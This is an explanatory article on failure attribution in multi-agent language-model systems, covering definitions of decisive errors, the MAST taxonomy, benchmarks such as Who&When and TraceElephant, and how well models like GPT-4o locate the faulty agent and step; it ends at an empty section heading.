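# Failure attribution in multi-agent language-model systems: finding the agent and step that caused a task to fail

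## What is failure attribution in a team of AI agents?

Failure attribution means finding which agent in a team of AI agents caused the team to fail, and at which step. Developers have mostly done this kind of debugging by hand, reading through long records of what each agent wrote. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating it and gave the problem its usual form, in which a method takes the record of one failed run and returns one agent and one step.

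In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, such as web search or a calculator. It works in a loop, reading what has happened so far, taking an action and receiving the result. A multi-agent system, or agent team, consists of several agents that work on one task by exchanging messages or results. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that plans the work and decides which agent acts next.

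Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a team in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The team outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chat, and it failed in ways that a single agent cannot. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

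A step is one action or message by one agent, and it is the smallest unit an investigator can blame. A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run, also called a log, trajectory or transcript. In engineering guidance from January 2026, Anthropic counts outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results as parts of the trace. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agents take turns, so exactly one acts at each step. A team whose agents work in parallel needs a convention for ordering their actions before the steps can be numbered.

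### A wrong answer about two museums

Suppose a user asks a team how many more visitors museum A had than museum B in 2023. Museum A had 4.6 million and museum B had 3.0 million, so the right answer is 1.6 million. The run, which is invented, goes like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Plans the work: find both figures for 2023, check them, subtract |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports 4.1 million for museum A, which is the figure for 2022 |
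| 3 | Researcher | Reports 3.0 million for museum B, correctly |
| 4 | Verifier | Approves both figures without checking the year |
| 5 | Calculator | Subtracts 3.0 from 4.1 and gets 1.1 million |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Gives the user the answer 1.1 million |

An evaluator who compares the answer with 1.6 million will mark the run as failed, but a developer can't tell from that alone what to repair. The calculator did the final subtraction correctly, so a developer who blamed it for the wrong result and installed a better one would still get 1.1 million. Rewriting the orchestrator's instructions for the final answer wouldn't help either. The error began at step 2, four steps before the wrong number reached the user, and in the trace that step looks like any other report of an attendance figure.

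If the researcher had reported 4.6 million, the later steps would have led to the right answer. This makes the researcher's mistake a decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Benchmarks usually label the earliest decisive error. But at step 4, the verifier could also have saved the run by checking the year and sending the researcher back, so a developer might want to repair both agents, even though the label names only one.

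A passing run can also mislead. If museum A had drawn the same number of visitors in both years, the researcher could have made the same mistake and the run would have passed. Anthropic notes that agents also behave differently from run to run, even with identical prompts. If a developer replaces the calculator, runs the team again and gets 1.6 million, the answer may have changed only because the researcher picked the right year the second time.

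Anthropic's engineers faced this problem when users complained that the company's research agents were "not finding obvious information". The cause could have been bad search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools, and the engineers could not tell which until they added tracing to the live system. OpenAI makes a similar case for grading traces in its developer guide *Trace grading*, saying that traces provide more data than a black-box evaluation for understanding why an agent succeeded or failed.

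In real runs, the gap between mistake and symptom is often wider than four steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures from their origin to the visible symptom and found a median of 5 recorded hops between the two. On runs from Who&When, a collection of failed runs with expert labels, the median distance was 5 steps for fabricated facts, 6 for faulty decisions and 8.5 for misread observations, though the last figure comes from only ten runs. Other agents usually accepted and repeated a fabricated fact within a few turns, while a misread observation tended to travel further before it surfaced. In 26 of 95 runs, the study also found that a second, causally independent fault contributed to the failure, so naming one agent and one step would give an incomplete answer.

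Mistakes also come in clusters. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of the steps that followed an incorrect step were themselves incorrect, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of this difference may come from hard stretches of a task, where any step is likely to go wrong, rather than from one mistake causing the next. Either way, someone who searches a trace for one wrong step will often find several.

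Counting every mistake can lead a developer to the wrong repair. In the same study, model judges assigned 46% of first mistakes to reasoning and planning and 24% to action. Of all mistakes, they assigned 35% to reasoning and planning and 45% to action. A developer who counted them all would work on how the agents carry out their actions, although more of the failures began in reasoning and planning. *FALAT* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing traces, notes that language models asked for a direct judgment often take a downstream mistake for the decisive one.

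### Neighbouring tasks

Attribution begins only after someone has established that a run failed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent teams, includes this condition in its definition. If an evaluation finds that the trace τ ended badly, written Z(τ) = 1, the attribution method returns an agent and a step. Otherwise it returns the empty set. Detecting the failure on the museum question requires knowing the figure of 1.6 million, which is easy on a benchmark with an answer key and much harder in ordinary use. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agent failures with those of a traditional program, which throws an exception at the point where it fails. The museum run did not crash, and a user who did not already know the answer would have had no reason to complain.

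Credit assignment is a problem in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. When a team receives one reward for its joint result, the training method has to divide that reward among agents or actions, after successes as well as failures. Qi and colleagues describe a credit-assignment technique that finds the agents that matter most to the result by randomising or masking one agent's actions and measuring how much the team's reward changes. But an agent can matter a great deal and still be blameless in a given run, as the museum orchestrator was when it wrote its sound plan, and the technique does not trace how a particular failure spread between agents. Credit assignment and failure attribution still share much of their mathematics, because both involve working out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

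Legal liability applies to people and organisations, so the researcher agent would not be a defendant. If a tourism board relied on the 1.1 million figure and lost money, a court might ask what the system's supplier had promised and whether the board should have checked the figure. Attributing the failure to step 2 would be at most evidence in such a dispute. When papers on attribution call an agent "responsible", they mean that the error entered there.

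Finally, classification puts a failure into a named category, or error mode. For example, "approved a figure without checking its year" could occur anywhere in a trace and in any team that has a verifier. A developer therefore still needs to locate the failure, but may also want its category because a mistake that recurs across hundreds of runs needs a different repair from one that happens once. The best-known list of error modes predates automated attribution by a few months.

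### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without fixed categories, name what they see in the material, and compare and merge the names until further material yields nothing new. Six experts worked through 150 traces and identified 14 error modes. To test the definitions, annotators labelled traces independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to a much larger set of traces. The latest version of the study, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams.

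The 14 modes fall into three categories:

- **System design issues** include disobeying the task specification. A team of programming agents, asked for a chess game that accepts standard move notation such as "Qd4", delivered one that accepts pairs of board coordinates.
- **Inter-agent misalignment** covers breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information. In one run an agent in charge of a phone application knew what form of username the login required and did not pass this on to its supervisor, which kept trying with the wrong one.
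- **Task verification** covers missing, incomplete or incorrect checks, and stopping too early. A verifier approved a chess program because the code compiled, without testing whether the game followed the rules of chess.

In the latest version, these categories account for 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% of the labelled failures. An earlier version, based on about 200 traces, reported 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still repeats those figures. The order of the categories is the same in both versions, so the difference matters little, but 200 traces are too few to justify two decimal places.

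Cemri and colleagues also reported that the teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the system. The frameworks were open-source, ran on older models such as GPT-4o, and were each tested on their own benchmark, so these rates can't be used to rank the frameworks or predict how a team built on the models of late 2026 would do. The list of failure modes is still more useful than the rates, though it too reflects the teams studied, whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that keep their own private context and found that three MAST modes, including step repetition and loss of conversation history, do not arise there, while several new ones do.

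The more serious limit for attribution is that an error mode need not be a cause. Cemri and colleagues found their modes in successful runs as well as failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied MAST to three newer models and found that incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so half of that model's successful runs contained a faulty check that did not make the task fail. The museum verifier's lapse would correctly be labelled incorrect verification, but the wrong figure had entered the run two steps earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also found that runs with the same MAST mode had begun to go wrong in different phases of the work.

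### Older roots in distributed computing

Engineers were tracing failures to their source in systems of many interacting parts long before those systems included language models. A large online service typically consists of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TraceDiag*, mention about 1,200 of them at Twitter and hundreds in Microsoft Exchange. When the service slows down or breaks, the engineers on call follow the chain of anomalies back to where it started, using performance indicators, logs and traces, which in this field are the paths of individual user requests through the services. They call this root-cause analysis.

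The survey *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (2024) describes spectrum-based techniques, which treat each request like a test case in software testing. A request passes if its trace looks normal and fails if it does not. A service that handles many failed requests and few normal ones gets a high suspicion score. Two services that always handle the same requests get the same score, so some methods add information about which service depends on which. In other methods, engineers restore a service or configuration that had changed. If the quality of the whole system recovers, the change was probably the root cause. The decisive error is defined by the same reasoning, applied to a single message from one agent.

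Both families assume that there is a faulty part to find, but systems engineers have long known that this assumption can be false. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. For such an accident, any attribution to one agent and one step is wrong.

A failing microservice usually produces a measurable sign, such as a timeout, an error code or a jump in response time, but an agent's mistake may not. The researcher's message at step 2 arrived promptly, in the right format and with a plausible number in it. To see the mistake, an investigator has to understand the question and know what the source said about each year. Agents also write free text, so no fixed threshold separates a normal message from an abnormal one.

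The other difficulty is that agents may handle the same task differently each time. Suspicion scores depend on many requests passing through the same services, but an agent given the same question twice may consult three sources the first time and ten the second, so step 2 of one run has no obvious counterpart in the other. This variation also makes the results of repair and retest harder to interpret. If the team succeeds after a correction, the correction may have worked, or the agents may have taken a different route.

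## When does one step count as the cause?

Zhang and colleagues defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Later papers, including *AgenTracer* (2025), *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adopted this definition.

In formal terms, a trace is a sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), in which aₜ is the action that one agent takes at step t and sₜ is the state of the system just before it. The outcome Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed run. An investigator leaves the earlier steps as they were, replaces aₜ with a correct action and lets the later steps change in response. If τ(i,t) stands for the modified trace, the decisive-error indicator is:

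Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

Several mistakes in one run can pass this test. Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest one as the principal cause.

In the museum run, either a correct figure at step 2 or a proper check at step 4 would have led to the right answer, so Δ(researcher, 2) = 1 and Δ(verifier, 4) = 1. C(τ) therefore has two members. The label goes to the researcher at step 2 by convention, because the test doesn't distinguish between the two steps.

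Three experts labelled the traces in Who&When, the collection that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition, by following a written guideline rather than running this test. They picked the agent first and then the step. If several agents had erred, they were to choose the one with the "most serious mistake", and they had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. An annotator who thought the verifier's mistake was worse than the researcher's would have labelled step 4, regardless of the formula's result. The guideline allowed some subjectivity, and the experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain before they discussed them.

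### What may a correction contain?

The formulas don't define a "correct" action. If an investigator replaces the orchestrator's plan at step 1 with the sentence "The answer is 1.6 million", the run will probably succeed. The same replacement works at steps 3, 5 and 6, so almost every step would pass the test. Zhang and colleagues rule out most of these cases by considering only actions that someone has already judged to be mistakes. But much of the attribution then depends on that judgement instead of the counterfactual test. The restriction also doesn't prevent the correction of a real mistake from including information the agent could not have known.

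*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) closes part of the loophole. In this benchmark, a model reads a failed run by a single agent in the simulated back office of an online shop and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark software discards the action's free-text fields, such as the reason for a refund, and shortens its other text fields. This prevents the model from passing the agent a plan, though it can still make the agent open a document it had skipped, for example.

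What happens after the correction is just as unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes any later mistakes as well, so correcting the first mistake would nearly always rescue the run, and the "decisive error" would nearly always be the first mistake. On a stricter reading, the later agents respond to the corrected message as they normally would and may still make mistakes of their own. Only the stricter reading makes the test informative, but it is hard to apply to runs that contain more than one mistake.

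Suppose the museum team has no verifier and the researcher also gets museum B wrong, reporting 3.3 million instead of 3.0 million. The calculator then gets 0.8 million. Correcting only museum A's figure gives 1.3 million, and correcting only museum B's gives 1.1 million. No single correction produces 1.6 million, so C(τ) is empty and the definition identifies no decisive error, although the researcher made two mistakes. If the verifier is put back, its failure to check properly becomes the only decisive error, because a proper check would have caught both wrong figures, even though the researcher introduced them.

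*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for diagnosing traces, extends the definition to such runs. When no single correction recovers the right answer, it chooses the one that reduces the failure most. Z stays at 1 after either correction, so this rule needs a graded measure of how bad an outcome is. If the measure is distance from the right answer, correcting museum A is better because it leaves the team off by 0.3 million instead of 0.5 million. *DCFA* instead uses a language model to estimate what answer would follow from a partly corrected trace, then uses a pretrained encoder to compare that answer's meaning with the right answer's. This may work for prose, but it is a doubtful way to rank numerical answers such as 1.3 million and 1.1 million.

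### When agents behave randomly

So far, a correction has either worked or failed. Because agents vary from run to run, the same correction may also work only some of the time. Canale and Soulis therefore compare success rates. They restore the run to its state before step t and let the agent continue k times from the corrected action a′ and k times from its original action aₜ. In the notation used above, the effect of the correction is:

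ρ(t, a′) = (share of continuations with Z = 0 after a′) − (share with Z = 0 after aₜ).

Suppose the museum team succeeds in nine of ten continuations after the researcher reports 4.6 million. After the researcher repeats 4.1 million, the team still succeeds in two of ten, because the verifier sometimes notices the error. The effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The original definition is the special case in which the two shares are 1 and 0. Subtracting the second share accounts for runs that recover without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed an agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

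Under this version, more than one step can qualify. In one 44-step run from Canale and Soulis, the agent failed because it did not send a customer a complete email about compensation for late deliveries. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 or 80 percentage points. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised it by 60 points. Each action was tested with only five continuations, so the difference between 60 and 80 points is a single success. Canale and Soulis accept this ambiguity and give credit for an effective repair, whether or not it coincides with the earliest cause.

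Someone who still wants one step has to decide how large an effect must be to count, and then which of the qualifying steps to choose. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the agent choose again at step t, without supplying a correct action, and reruns everything that follows many times. But rerunning from step 1 also gives every later agent another chance. The orchestrator's sound plan would seem to matter a great deal, because the researcher might pick the right year the second time. Shah therefore chooses the point of commitment, the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by a statistically detectable amount.

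In the museum run, retrying step 5 would not help, because the calculator would subtract the same two numbers. Retrying step 4 can help if the verifier sometimes checks the year, in which case Shah's rule attributes the failure to the verifier. If the verifier never checks the year, the rule attributes the failure to the researcher. The attribution therefore depends on how the verifier would have behaved if step 4 had been rerun.

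Shah also offers a way to divide the blame. The museum failure required lapses by both the researcher and the verifier. If an investigator holds either lapse fixed, the other looks fully responsible, so the two shares add up to about twice the total blame. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting by averaging each step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added.

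Suppose that each of the two agents would err 30% of the time if given another chance. If both choose again, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one mistake stays and only the other agent chooses again, the probability is 0.3. If both mistakes stay, it is 1. The researcher's mistake therefore adds 0.21 to the probability of failure when it comes first in the calculation and 0.70 when it comes second, which averages to 0.455. The verifier's mistake has the same share, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 0.91. When there are two wrong figures and no verifier, the calculation gives the two mistakes equal shares, although neither counts as a cause under the original definition.

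Shah tested the method on a synthetic run with this structure, where the right division was known in advance. The method gave the two faulty steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about 0. This confirms that the arithmetic works, but doesn't show that the method would work on a real team. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer runs Shah has to estimate the shares from a sample of them.

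### Blaming the missed check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also attribute the failure to the verifier, but for a different reason. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, each labelled with the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. In the notation used here, this is the smallest t after which every feasible continuation of the run ends with Z = 1. They treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch it. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, they blame the verifier. Under their definition, the decisive step in the museum run is therefore step 4, whereas Zhang and colleagues would choose step 2.

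Without the remark about explicit jobs, the formula gives a different answer. After step 4, the orchestrator could still, by luck, have wondered about the year and looked it up. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure was not inevitable until the orchestrator answered at step 6, and most failures would be attributed to the last step or one close to it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting only the recoveries that some agent was responsible for making. The label therefore depends on the team's division of labour as well as on what happened. If the team had no verifier, the same message from the researcher at step 2 would become the decisive step.

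The two rules suit different repairs. A developer who expects researcher agents to make occasional mistakes, and relies on checks to catch them, will want to know that a check failed. But if the researcher often confuses years, the developer will want to know about step 2, since even a better verifier would have to send the work back each time.

Annotators can apply Chen and colleagues' rule fairly consistently. Before any discussion, their three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But a method that names step 2 in the museum run would be right under Who&When's definition and wrong under TraceElephant's. Both benchmarks report the result as step-level accuracy, and Chen and colleagues compare their scores with the older ones when they study the value of fuller traces. Some of the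 difference between these scores may come from the definitions.

### Failures without a point of no return

An agent can also fail by stopping too soon. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a run in which an airline's agent had to change a reservation. The agent looked up the customer's details and then handed the case to a human without making the change, although nothing it had done prevented the right result. The paper calls this kind of failure, in which the agent stops while the goal is still achievable, an omission. It contrasts omissions with harmful actions, which make the goal unachievable.

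Naagarajan and Streif measured how often failures contain a harmful action. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and succeeds or fails based on the final state of a database. Because the benchmark includes the correct list of database changes, they could stop a failed run after each step and test whether making those changes would still produce the right final state. A step is decisive if the correct changes would have worked before it but not after it. They found such a step in 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. The other 530 were omissions, for which they label the point where the agent gave up. That point is usually at the end of the run, so a rule that always picks the last step can score well without examining the run.

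The share varied enormously when they applied similar tests elsewhere:

| Task | Model behind the agent | Failed runs | Share with a verifiable decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Llama 3.1 8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, shop | Llama 3.1 8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral 24B | 30 | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | CoderForge 32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
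| τ²-bench, telecoms | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

The shares vary with the task and the model. They come from single agents running on models that are now old and mostly small, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent team fails by omission. They also depend on the exact test. For software repair, Naagarajan and Streif counted a run as unrecoverable if the program still failed its tests after they applied the known repair. When they checked only whether the repair could still be applied to the changed files, the unrecoverable share rose from 7.6% to 52.4%.

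Those 89% of τ-bench failures may still have a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. If the airline agent had changed the reservation instead of handing over the case, the run would have succeeded, so the handover passes their test. But other steps may pass too, because the agent could have made the change at any point after it had the details it needed. Unlike a harmful action, an omission occurs at every step where the agent could have acted, so an annotator who must choose one step needs a convention.

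### Several plausible causes

Most long traces contain several errors that an annotator could pick as the cause. TRAIL, a collection published in 2025, contains 143 traces of agents that search for information or repair software, in which human annotators marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one error in 81.1% of the traces, with an average of 4.01 per trace. Mistakes are therefore common, but a run doesn't necessarily have four causes, since many of the marked errors may have made no difference to the outcome.

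*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the search for a single cause is misguided even in principle. Agents can often reach the same goal by different routes, so where a run went wrong depends on which route the observer had in mind. An analyst who expects a team to search the web first will fault the step where it began writing code, while another may consider that step a good start. The paper therefore defines the result of attribution as a set of plausible steps, each with a reason.

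In and colleagues built a benchmark, MP-Bench, to test this idea. It contains 289 runs, 169 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 120 from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled. They hired three specialists through a freelance platform, after interviews and trial annotations. Each specialist worked alone through every step of every run, decided whether the step had helped to cause the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

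The specialists often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, only 16.2% had all three votes, 27.8% had two, and 56.1% had one. Some of this disagreement surely reflects different perspectives, as In and colleagues suggest, but a step with one vote may also be a mistake that the other two specialists overlooked, or a minor flaw that only a stricter reader would mark. The specialists had no common rule for what counts as a cause. TraceElephant's annotators agreed more, at least partly because they had such a rule and had to choose one step.

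In and colleagues rank the steps by how many of the three specialists marked them. To test a language model, they run it three times on the same trace, rank the steps by how often it names them, and compare this ranking with the specialists'. Their measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top places. On the Magentic-One runs, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44, against 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter runs of the automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, against 0.31. The best combinations of three different models, with one answer from each, scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.82 on the shorter ones.

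In and colleagues conclude from these results that earlier benchmarks understated how well language models attribute failures. The scores are well above chance, and a model that names a defensible step deserves some credit. But In and colleagues changed the models, labels and scoring together from those in the original Who&When experiments, so the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from accepting several causes. The score of 0.44 on the longer runs also leaves considerable room for error.

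### One label or several?

The case for a single label is mostly practical. *AgenTracer* argues that a trace may contain many minor deviations, and that a developer debugging it has to separate these from the error that made the final outcome wrong. A list of four errors doesn't show which one that was. A single label is also easy to score because a method either identifies the step or doesn't, so researchers can compare hundreds of methods without having anyone judge the quality of an explanation. Even In and colleagues, who identify several plausible causes, rank them, which effectively gives the developer a place to start.

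However, a single label can cause good answers to be marked wrong. A method that identifies the museum verifier's real fault scores zero under the earliest-error rule. Canale and Soulis raise this objection and give some evidence that it matters. They scored 13 models twice on the same failures, once by whether their repairs worked and once by whether they chose the step that most other models chose. The two rankings were only loosely correlated (0.43). This evidence is at most suggestive, because the second score used labels from models rather than experts.

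As a compromise, a benchmark could accept any mistake in Zhang and colleagues' set C(τ), which contains every mistake whose correction would have rescued the run. Both the researcher and the verifier would then count as right answers, and scoring would remain as simple as before. But finding the whole set takes many reruns, because someone has to restore the run at each suspected mistake, correct it and let the team continue, and repeat this several times if the agents behave randomly.

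## Can a language model find the faulty step by reading the trace?

Rerunning a failed run many times takes a lot of compute, and a developer often has only the trace to start from. The developer can instead give the trace to a language model and ask which agent went wrong and at which step. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in May 2025, using whichever method worked best for each question, GPT-4o named the labelled agent in about half of the runs and the labelled step in about one in seven. The strongest models of 2026 find the step in nearly half of the short traces but miss it in most of the long ones.

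### The Who&When dataset

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. The tasks come from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and AssistantBench, a set of realistic and time-consuming web tasks. Both have known answers, so failed runs were easy to identify.

For 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question and chose its agents' names, instructions and tools. All of these agents ran on GPT-4o. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, including an orchestrator, a web browser agent and a file reader. Counting each generated team separately, there are 127 systems. The CaptainAgent traces have 5 to 10 steps, and the Magentic-One traces have 5 to 130. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives averages of 8.7 and 51.6 steps, so the two subsets pose quite different problems.

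The three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. First, they divided the runs equally, and each expert gave a reason for every label and marked the doubtful ones. In the second round, they discussed the doubtful labels until all three were persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any problems and relabelled runs where necessary.

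The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, for example, they had to go through its browser history and visit the sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A language model that reads only the trace can't make that check. Zhang and colleagues report disagreement between the experts only for the doubtful labels, so the models' scores can't be compared with the score of one human working alone.

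### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that use ordinary prompts and no extra training. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the user's question and the complete trace. It must name the agent directly responsible for the failure, the step where that agent first made a mistake, and the reason. It must pick an agent even if no mistake is obvious.

For the museum run, the model would be given all six steps at once. To identify step 2 as the faulty step, it would have to detect that the researcher's figure of 4.1 million is for 2022. It could do that only if its training data had included the attendance figures or if the trace included the researcher's source. Otherwise, the most visible fault is the verifier's missing check at step 4, and the model might well name that step instead.

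The step-by-step method gives the model the trace up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. Each time, the model checks whether the newest action contains an error that could hinder the solution, and the search ends at the first "yes". In the museum run, the model should accept the orchestrator's plan at step 1 and flag the researcher's figure at step 2. If it misses the wrong year at step 2, it may still flag step 4, but that attributes the failure to the verifier. If it flags the plan at step 1, the search ends before reaching the wrong figure. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid being overly critical, presumably to prevent such early stops.

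Even a low rate of false alarms can make a model miss errors late in a long trace. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and stops at the first step it flags, its chance of getting through 25 sound steps is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. It would therefore miss most errors at step 26, even if it recognised every real error it reached.

In binary search, the model decides which half of the trace is more likely to contain the most critical mistake. It then receives only that half and decides again, until one step is left. The museum run takes three decisions: steps 1–3 over steps 4–6, then steps 1–2 over step 3, then step 2 over step 1. If the model chooses steps 4–6 at the start because of the missing check, it can no longer reach step 2. A 52-step trace takes six decisions, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time would find the right step in 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of such traces.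 (The pseudocode differs slightly from the prompt. It shows the model only the first half and asks whether that half contains an error.)

The methods also differ in how much the model has to read. For the museum run, it reads six steps with all-at-once and 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 with binary search. With step-by-step, it reads 1 + 2 = 3 if it stops at step 2, but 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 if it goes to the end. On the hand-crafted runs, the reported token counts were 17,106 for all-at-once, 34,659 for binary search and 87,720 for step-by-step.

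### Results with GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of runs in which each method named the labelled agent (agent-level accuracy) and the share in which it named the exact labelled step (step-level accuracy). They tested each method with and without giving it the correct answer to the user's question. Testing without the answer is closer to ordinary use, where it is usually unavailable.

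| Method | Right answer given | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | Yes | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step-by-step | Yes | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | Yes | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| All-at-once | No | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
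| Step-by-step | No | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | No | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

When given the whole trace at once, GPT-4o named the right agent in 51% to 55% of runs, more than with either of the other methods. It did much worse at finding the step. On the algorithm-generated runs, it found the right step 12.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for random choice. Without the task's correct answer, all three methods scored below 19.1% on these runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a broad view to compare agents but struggles to pick out one detail from a long text. Step-by-step without the answer named the right agent in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 29.1% for random choice, although they write that every method beats chance at naming the agent.

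The 19.1% figure for random guessing looks too high. A random guess on a trace of n steps is right with probability 1/n, and these traces average 8.7 steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts chance at 11.9% for the same runs. GPT-4o's all-at-once scores are about equal to that figure, and the other two methods score somewhat higher.

On the hand-crafted runs, the best step-level score (8.8%) and the worst (3.5%) differ by only about three runs, which is weak evidence of which method is better. The study's headline scores, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are simple averages across the two subsets and across the settings with and without the answer, so the 58 hand-crafted runs count as much as the other 126.

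Knowing the right answer can narrow the search. In the museum run, a correct answer of 1.6 million implies that museum A had 4.6 million visitors or museum B had 2.5 million, if only one figure is wrong. This points to step 2 or step 3 and rules out the calculator. On the algorithm-generated runs, giving the model the answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy at naming the faulty step from 15.3% to 25.5%. The answer didn't help in every case, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did. At naming the step, all-at-once did slightly better without the answer on the algorithm-generated runs, as did step-by-step on the hand-crafted runs, where binary search scored the same either way.

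### Longer traces and stronger methods

Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-crafted runs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. Agent-level and step-level accuracy both fell as the traces grew longer. Step-level accuracy was more sensitive to length, and it was close to zero with all three methods on the longest traces. Accuracy declined most steeply with the step-by-step method, as one would expect if false alarms accumulate.

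A developer may not need the exact step, because a rough location saves a lot of reading. All-at-once rarely found the exact step, but its prediction was within five steps of the label in 43.1% of the hand-crafted runs, compared with 36.2% for binary search and 33.6% for step-by-step. This eleven-step window covers about a fifth of an average hand-crafted trace and all of the shortest ones, so some of these predictions were close by chance.

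The study also combined two methods, using all-at-once to pick an agent and then step-by-step to examine only that agent's steps. This raised step-level accuracy on the hand-crafted runs to 12.3%, from 7.9% for step-by-step alone, while agent-level accuracy stayed at 57.0%. The combination used 149,177 tokens, more than the total for running both methods separately, probably because false alarms about other agents no longer ended the search early, so the model read further into each trace.

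Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave mixed results. OpenAI's o1 had higher step-level accuracy than GPT-4o, at 13.8% against 7.9% with the step-by-step method and 10.3% against 4.4% with all-at-once. Its agent-level accuracy with all-at-once was lower, at 41.4% against 54.3%. DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o on three of the four measures. The comparison with o1 isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues had to reword the original prompt after it was flagged under OpenAI's usage policy.

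Prompting the model to give reasons made a clearer difference. Without that request, GPT-4o's agent-level accuracy with the all-at-once method fell by 7.4 points on the algorithm-generated runs.

### Totals over many runs

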